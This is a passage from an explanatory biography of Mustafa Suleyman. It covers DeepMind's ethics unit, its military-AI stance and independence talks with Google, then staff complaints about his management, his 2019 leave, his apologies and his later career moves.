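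The obvious objection was that DeepMind was paying for the study of problems it might itself cause. If it hired or funded many of the people who knew most about AI ethics, fewer of them would be free to criticise it. Quartz added that there was no sign the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. Suleyman expected the charge of "in-housing" and said he shared the critics' concerns, but he thought companies, governments and academics had to do more than attack one another. Coyle said she could say whatever she liked, and that universities were bad at this kind of research because they reward people for staying within one discipline. Bostrom replied that DeepMind would be one voice among many.

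These replies address freedom of speech better than they address money. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit's five principles included openness about funding, but DeepMind told WIRED UK that it might keep the amounts secret. If it did, readers would know that DeepMind had paid for a study but not whether the sum was large enough to matter to the researchers. The fellows also had no vote on any DeepMind project. They had less formal independence than the health panel, which had its own budget and published an annual report.

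Suleyman may not have wanted outsiders to have much more power than this. Hodson reported that Mike Bracken, a member of the health panel, resigned in December 2017 because he thought it was more window-dressing than real oversight. Several people familiar with the episode said that Bracken had asked for the panel to have powers like those of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman "scoffed". DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, argued that the panel's freedom to speak openly was the more radical arrangement.

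It is unclear how Ethics & Society ended. Its launch is well documented, but there are few public records of it after 2018, and it never became a lasting institution like the Partnership.

### Military AI

Suleyman took a public position on autonomous weapons before the issue caused a crisis at Google. In August 2017 he and Musk were among 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed an open letter urging the United Nations to protect people from weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

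By then Google was working with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

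Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* named Suleyman among those who resisted the Pentagon work but did not describe anything he did. The New York Times's *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (2018) reported more generally that DeepMind's executives were "completely opposed" to military and surveillance work and that its employees had protested against the contract. According to Turner and Bergen's *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (2019), he later joined a small group inside Google, formed after the protests, that vetted particular projects. His opposition was probably real, given what he had already signed, but the petition and the resignations are a better-documented explanation for Google's retreat.

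The restrictions did not last. TIME reported that about 5% of DeepMind's staff signed a letter in May 2024 objecting to Google's contracts with military organisations. According to Fortune (2026), Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025 and signed a new deal with the Pentagon in 2026. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had tried to stop the deal, said Google had accepted it could not veto how the military used its models. If the 2014 agreement was as broad as Hassabis described, it no longer has much practical effect.

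### Project Mario

The most ambitious attempt at oversight was a series of private talks with Google about making DeepMind more independent, code-named Project Mario. The fullest account is in an excerpt from Mallaby's book that first appeared in *Colossus*. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for the biography, so DeepMind's side is probably better represented than Google's.

The first plan was a "3-3-3" board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either company would have needed the votes of at least two independents to outvote the other. That would have been much stronger oversight than Suleyman had allowed the health panel. By 2016 the plan had reached a term sheet, a short outline of a deal that comes before the full contract, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected.

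Hassabis and Suleyman then planned to raise $5 billion from outside to pay for independence, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Hodson reported that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At about $1.30 to the pound, $5 billion would have covered losses at that rate for more than 13 years. But losses grew to £477 million in 2019, and at that rate the money would have lasted only eight years, and Hoffman's pledge alone less than two. These estimates exclude anything Google might have wanted in return for giving up the company.

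DeepMind could not simply leave, because Google owned it. Its bargaining power came mostly from its staff. Hodson found that many of them felt more loyalty to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, which had reason to fear they would leave for a competitor. A credible offer of outside money strengthened that threat.

The founders also proposed a new legal form, the "global interest company". It would have no shares and pay no dividends, and its leaders would have a duty to follow its charter. The founders wanted to stop any owner, including Google, from directing AGI for its own profit. Under this proposal, Google would have no shares in a laboratory it had bought and supported for years.

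Pichai made a counter-proposal that would have separated DeepMind's research from DeepMind Applied. This made some sense for Google, since Applied already worked on its products. It was awkward for Suleyman, who was campaigning for the independence of the whole company while running the part with the most immediate commercial use.

The two sides got as far as another term sheet in 2018, but it collapsed when John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, left for Apple that April. The agreement evidently lacked firm support higher up, since one executive's departure was enough to end it.

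### Google's refusal

The Wall Street Journal put the end of the talks three years later. In May 2021 its reporter Parmy Olson wrote that DeepMind had told staff in late April that the negotiations were over, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). Both accounts could be true if the 2018 deal failed but discussions continued in some form. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which drew on an interview with Mallaby, says that lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years. That fits the main effort of 2015 to 2018 better than the full period to 2021. Suleyman had left DeepMind by the end of 2019, so he had no known part in the final refusal.

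According to Olson, DeepMind argued that no single company should control an AI as powerful as the one it hoped to build. That argument became stronger when Google absorbed the Streams team in 2018 despite DeepMind's public promises.

Google had serious reasons too. It told DeepMind that non-profit status made no sense after all the money it had put in. It had paid hundreds of millions of pounds for the laboratory and then covered the laboratory's growing losses. Google's executives said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI, and Alphabet's shareholders could fairly have asked why it was giving up control of technology it expected to depend on. DeepMind's own case was also weakened by the fact that independence would have given Hassabis and Suleyman more power as well, and only the three independent board members in the first plan would have represented anyone outside the two companies.

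Google kept control and put DeepMind's future work under its own Advanced Technology Review Council, which Olson said consisted mostly of senior Google executives. DeepMind responded that it had explored different structures "over the years" and still had operational autonomy.

Suleyman was still ambivalent about these experiments in an interview with Hoffman released as Suleyman joined Greylock in 2022. Silicon UK reported him as saying that "mistakes" had been made over the oversight board and that he wasn't sure the work was "definitely successful", though he still thought "radical experimentation" was essential. According to Mallaby, Suleyman and Hassabis both later concluded that the talks with Google had been futile. Axios commented in 2026 that the arrangement Hassabis failed to escape may now be his biggest advantage, because Google can pay for AI research from its own profits while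 OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money.

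## The complaints, the 2019 leave, the Google post and the 2022 departure

While Suleyman was negotiating with Google over DeepMind's independence, some of his staff were complaining about how he treated them. The complaints were not public at the time, and DeepMind did not mention them when it explained his leave in the summer of 2019 or his move to Google at the end of that year. The Wall Street Journal reported them in January 2021. Business Insider added details that August, and Mallaby added more in his 2026 biography of Hassabis.

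Nobody has published the complaints themselves, the outside lawyer's findings or any settlement. The firmest evidence is a short statement by Google and DeepMind, along with what Suleyman has admitted. Much of the rest comes from former colleagues who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### What staff complained about

In a podcast interview with Reid Hoffman, published with Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman* in January 2022, Suleyman said that in about 2017 and 2018 "a couple of colleagues made a complaint about my management style". But Business Insider found years of complaints that followed a similar pattern of bullying and public humiliation, according to Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him*. One former employee told Business Insider that Suleyman used to say, "I crush people."

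The two versions are hard to compare, because "a couple" may count only formal complaints, and people can be unhappy for years without making one. CNBC's report, carried by The Standard, also suggests more than two. An anonymous source told CNBC that a number of complaints had gone to a member of the panel that scrutinised DeepMind's health work. This was a strange route for a staff grievance, since the panel had no authority over how DeepMind treated its employees. Complaints made before the panel closed in late 2018 would fit Suleyman's dates.

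The reported allegations include harsh language, humiliation in front of colleagues, intimidating messages and the use of communication channels outside Google's own. A company cannot easily check messages sent through outside channels. The allegations did not include violence or sexual harassment. An employee filed a complaint of sexual assault at DeepMind in December 2019, but Fortune (2022) reported that it was against a senior researcher, not Suleyman.

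Business Insider also reported that at least two incidents had led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. A settlement does not prove an allegation, because companies sometimes pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a dispute. But a company is unlikely to pay this much over complaints it considers trivial.

### The lawyer's review

Google and DeepMind confirmed the investigation on 27 January 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal's report. In a joint statement to CNBC, they said they had looked into concerns about Suleyman's management style "with the assistance of an external lawyer". As a result, he had started professional development training and was "not managing large teams". The training was still going on more than a year after he left DeepMind.

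The companies would not say what the lawyer had concluded, and DeepMind said it would be wrong to comment on confidential employee matters. Mallaby reported that the review found misconduct. The measures the companies confirmed make this easy to believe, since an employer would be unlikely to keep an executive away from large teams if he had been cleared. After the news broke, DeepMind's leaders told staff in an email obtained by Business Insider that Suleyman's "management style fell short" of the standard they expected.

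It is less clear how independent the review was. Press reports described an investigation by a law firm, but the companies described an inquiry they carried out with a lawyer's assistance, which could have left the important judgements to them. Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, recused himself, a sensible precaution because he had known Suleyman since childhood and had founded the company with him.

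Mallaby suggests that the inquiry was nevertheless convenient for Hassabis. This is his interpretation of Hassabis's motives, and no published document shows that Hassabis wanted the review to end in his co-founder's departure. By 2019, though, the plan to make DeepMind independent had stalled, a plan for Suleyman to run applied AI at Google had failed, and Suleyman's health team had moved to Google, so his position at DeepMind was awkward with or without the complaints. Mallaby's suggestion is more interesting because he might be expected to be generous to Hassabis, having spent more than thirty hours talking to him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. If Hassabis did benefit, that would not make the complaints any less true.

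### "Time out" or "placed on leave"

Bloomberg first reported the leave on 21 August 2019. Business Insider later reported that the leave had begun in July, so Suleyman had probably been away for several weeks by then.

DeepMind told Bloomberg that Suleyman was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". Turner and Bergen, who wrote the story, described him as "placed on leave", which implies that someone else had made the decision. They connected the leave with controversy over some of his projects, though DeepMind's spokeswoman gave no reason and Suleyman did not answer their emails. When he resurfaced in December, Shead (2019) recalled in *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding* that he had said that summer he needed a "break to recharge".

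Suleyman has since given a different account, saying that he accepted a sabbatical under threat of a formal procedure. This is probably the most accurate account, because it explains why the earlier two differed. He could have agreed to go, which allowed DeepMind to speak of time out, while having so little choice that Bloomberg's phrase was also fair. His account also helps him slightly, since stepping aside before a formal procedure lets him say that it never found against him.

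DeepMind's statement may have been literally true, but it misled people about the cause. Sifted's *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave* (2019) reported speculation about a rift with Google over how to make money from AI. Turner and Bergen devoted much of their article to the Royal Free affair and to Suleyman's removal from the daily running of the health team in late 2018. These guesses were reasonable given the public facts, and tension with Google may have played some part, but none of them concerned his treatment of staff.

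Money is another possible explanation. When Google bought DeepMind, it paid shareholders an initial sum and promised the founders further performance-based payments. Shead reported that the period for these payments ended in March 2019, a few months before the leave. At the time of the sale, Suleyman owned 867,672 of the company's 16,406,358 shares, or about 5.3%, while Hassabis owned about 21%. Leaving would have cost Suleyman less once the payments ended, but that doesn't explain why he went on leave first or why his employer later gave him management training.

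### The announcement of December 2019

Suleyman announced on Twitter on 5 December 2019 that he would join Google in January. He would work with Kent Walker, its chief legal officer, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, on the "opportunities & impacts of applied AI technologies". SiliconANGLE's *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to join its AI team* (2019) reported that he would help shape AI policy but that his exact role was unspecified.

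Hassabis confirmed the departure the same day in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), a long DeepMind post about the company's progress. He first introduced Lila Ibrahim and Koray Kavukcuoglu, two executives who were leading much of the company's work, and wrote of a leadership team with "seasoned experience". He then announced that Suleyman was leaving "as we enter this next phase" and credited him with helping to get DeepMind off the ground and with projects on data-centre energy, Android batteries, Google Play and health. The tribute was warm, but Hassabis did not mention the complaints, the review or Suleyman's years of work on ethics and oversight.

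A company has good reasons to keep a personnel matter private, including to protect the people who complained, but DeepMind could have announced the move more briefly. Anyone reading the post would have thought a successful founder was simply moving on, and the staff who had complained about him had to read it too.

### Was the Google job a promotion?

Suleyman's title at Google was vice president of AI product management and AI policy. Tech Brew, summarising Business Insider, called the job a promotion and reported that only two layers of management separated him from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. It compared Google's tolerance of Suleyman with how quickly the company had parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team and produced research that challenged Google's direction on large language models.

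In January 2021, Google and DeepMind described the post very differently, saying he was in an "individual contributor role", the usual corporate term for a specialist job that doesn't involve managing people. At DeepMind he had run a division, and its health team alone had grown to about 100 people before it moved to Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had lost most of his management duties because of the complaints.

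The job was a demotion in that it gave Suleyman less power over other people, which addressed the problem staff had complained about, but it may well have raised his status. A vice president with a line to Google's senior lawyers and scientists can influence policy without a large staff, and the title showed outsiders that Google still valued him. People who had complained could reasonably resent that. Calling the move a promotion is accurate about the job's prestige but leaves out the authority over staff that Google took away.

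His reported seat on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council is harder to judge. Tech Brew listed it among the benefits of the move and noted that Bloomberg had called the council the Google ethics board "with actual power". But Turner and Bergen had reported in August 2019, before he had the Google job, that he served on a small internal group that vetted particular projects. If this was the same body, he already had the seat before the move. The council took on oversight of DeepMind in 2021. If Suleyman was still a member then, he had a say over his old laboratory, which he had spent years trying to free from this kind of internal body.

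### The apologies

Suleyman first apologized publicly in January 2021, in reply to questions from the Wall Street Journal. He said he had accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style was at times "not constructive". He added, "I apologize unequivocally to those who were affected."

He went further a year later in the interview with Hoffman, saying "I really screwed up." He said he had been demanding and "pretty relentless", with unreasonable expectations of what people should deliver and when. This had created "a very rough environment for some people", and he was sorry for the hurt it had caused. He said he had focused too much on speed and too little on how people felt. He had been working with a coach for several years, and the coach had recently interviewed people who had reported to Suleyman at DeepMind to collect their criticisms.

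Suleyman apologized directly both times and did not blame the people who complained, but he admitted to less than his former colleagues alleged. He spoke about pressure and pace but not about humiliation or intimidation. Saying that he "drove people too hard" also makes the fault sound like too much ambition, which is fairly easy for an entrepreneur to admit.

The interview was a friendly place to make the second apology. Hoffman had known Suleyman for more than a decade, had backed DeepMind's bid for independence and was now welcoming him to his own firm. Hoffman chose to raise the complaints, but he presented them as part of an "infinite learner" story and did not ask what Suleyman had done. The people who complained have not said publicly whether they accepted either apology or whether the coaching worked.

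### The people who defended him

Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist who had sat on the health review panel, defended Suleyman when the complaints became public. She told CNBC that claims of bullying should always be taken seriously and that she was glad he had apologised, but that from her own dealings with him she had always been "a big fan" and still was. Hoffman also spoke warmly of him, and Shead had reported in 2019 that he had many admirers inside and outside Google.

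Their opinions are only weak evidence about the complaints, because neither depended on Suleyman for a job. Burbidge was an unpaid outsider whom he wanted to impress, and Hoffman was a friend and potential backer. A manager who bullies junior staff may be charming to people like them, so their good experiences and the complaints could both be accurate.

Jim Gao's memories of the cooling project are more relevant, because he worked with Suleyman inside the company. Suleyman's impatience got that project moving within two weeks, which was useful to an engineer whose idea needed a sponsor, but it could have felt very different to someone who had to meet his deadlines every week.

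The anonymous critics' accounts also call for some caution. One source told CNBC that some of Google's more technical staff regarded Suleyman as an imposter because he had no technical background. People who thought this might have been more willing to believe the worst of him. But that cannot explain the whole case against him, since the companies confirmed the concerns and Suleyman apologised for his conduct.

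### Leaving Google

Suleyman left Google in January 2022, two years after starting there, to become a venture partner at Greylock, where he would advise young companies and invest in AI start-ups. Bloomberg's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Exits Google for VC Firm Greylock* (2022) called his time at the company "turbulent". It attributed the 2019 leave to controversy over his projects, even though Google and DeepMind had confirmed the inquiry into his management a year earlier. There is no evidence that the complaints forced him out of Google, and he told Hoffman that he was attracted by the chance to work with founders who took risks.

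Within months, he co-founded Inflection AI with Hoffman and Karen Simonyan, and in March 2024 he became chief executive of Microsoft AI. In March 2026, he and Nadella announced in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that he was handing day-to-day leadership of Microsoft's Copilot assistant to Jacob Andreou to concentrate on building models. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he was still chief executive of Microsoft AI that December.
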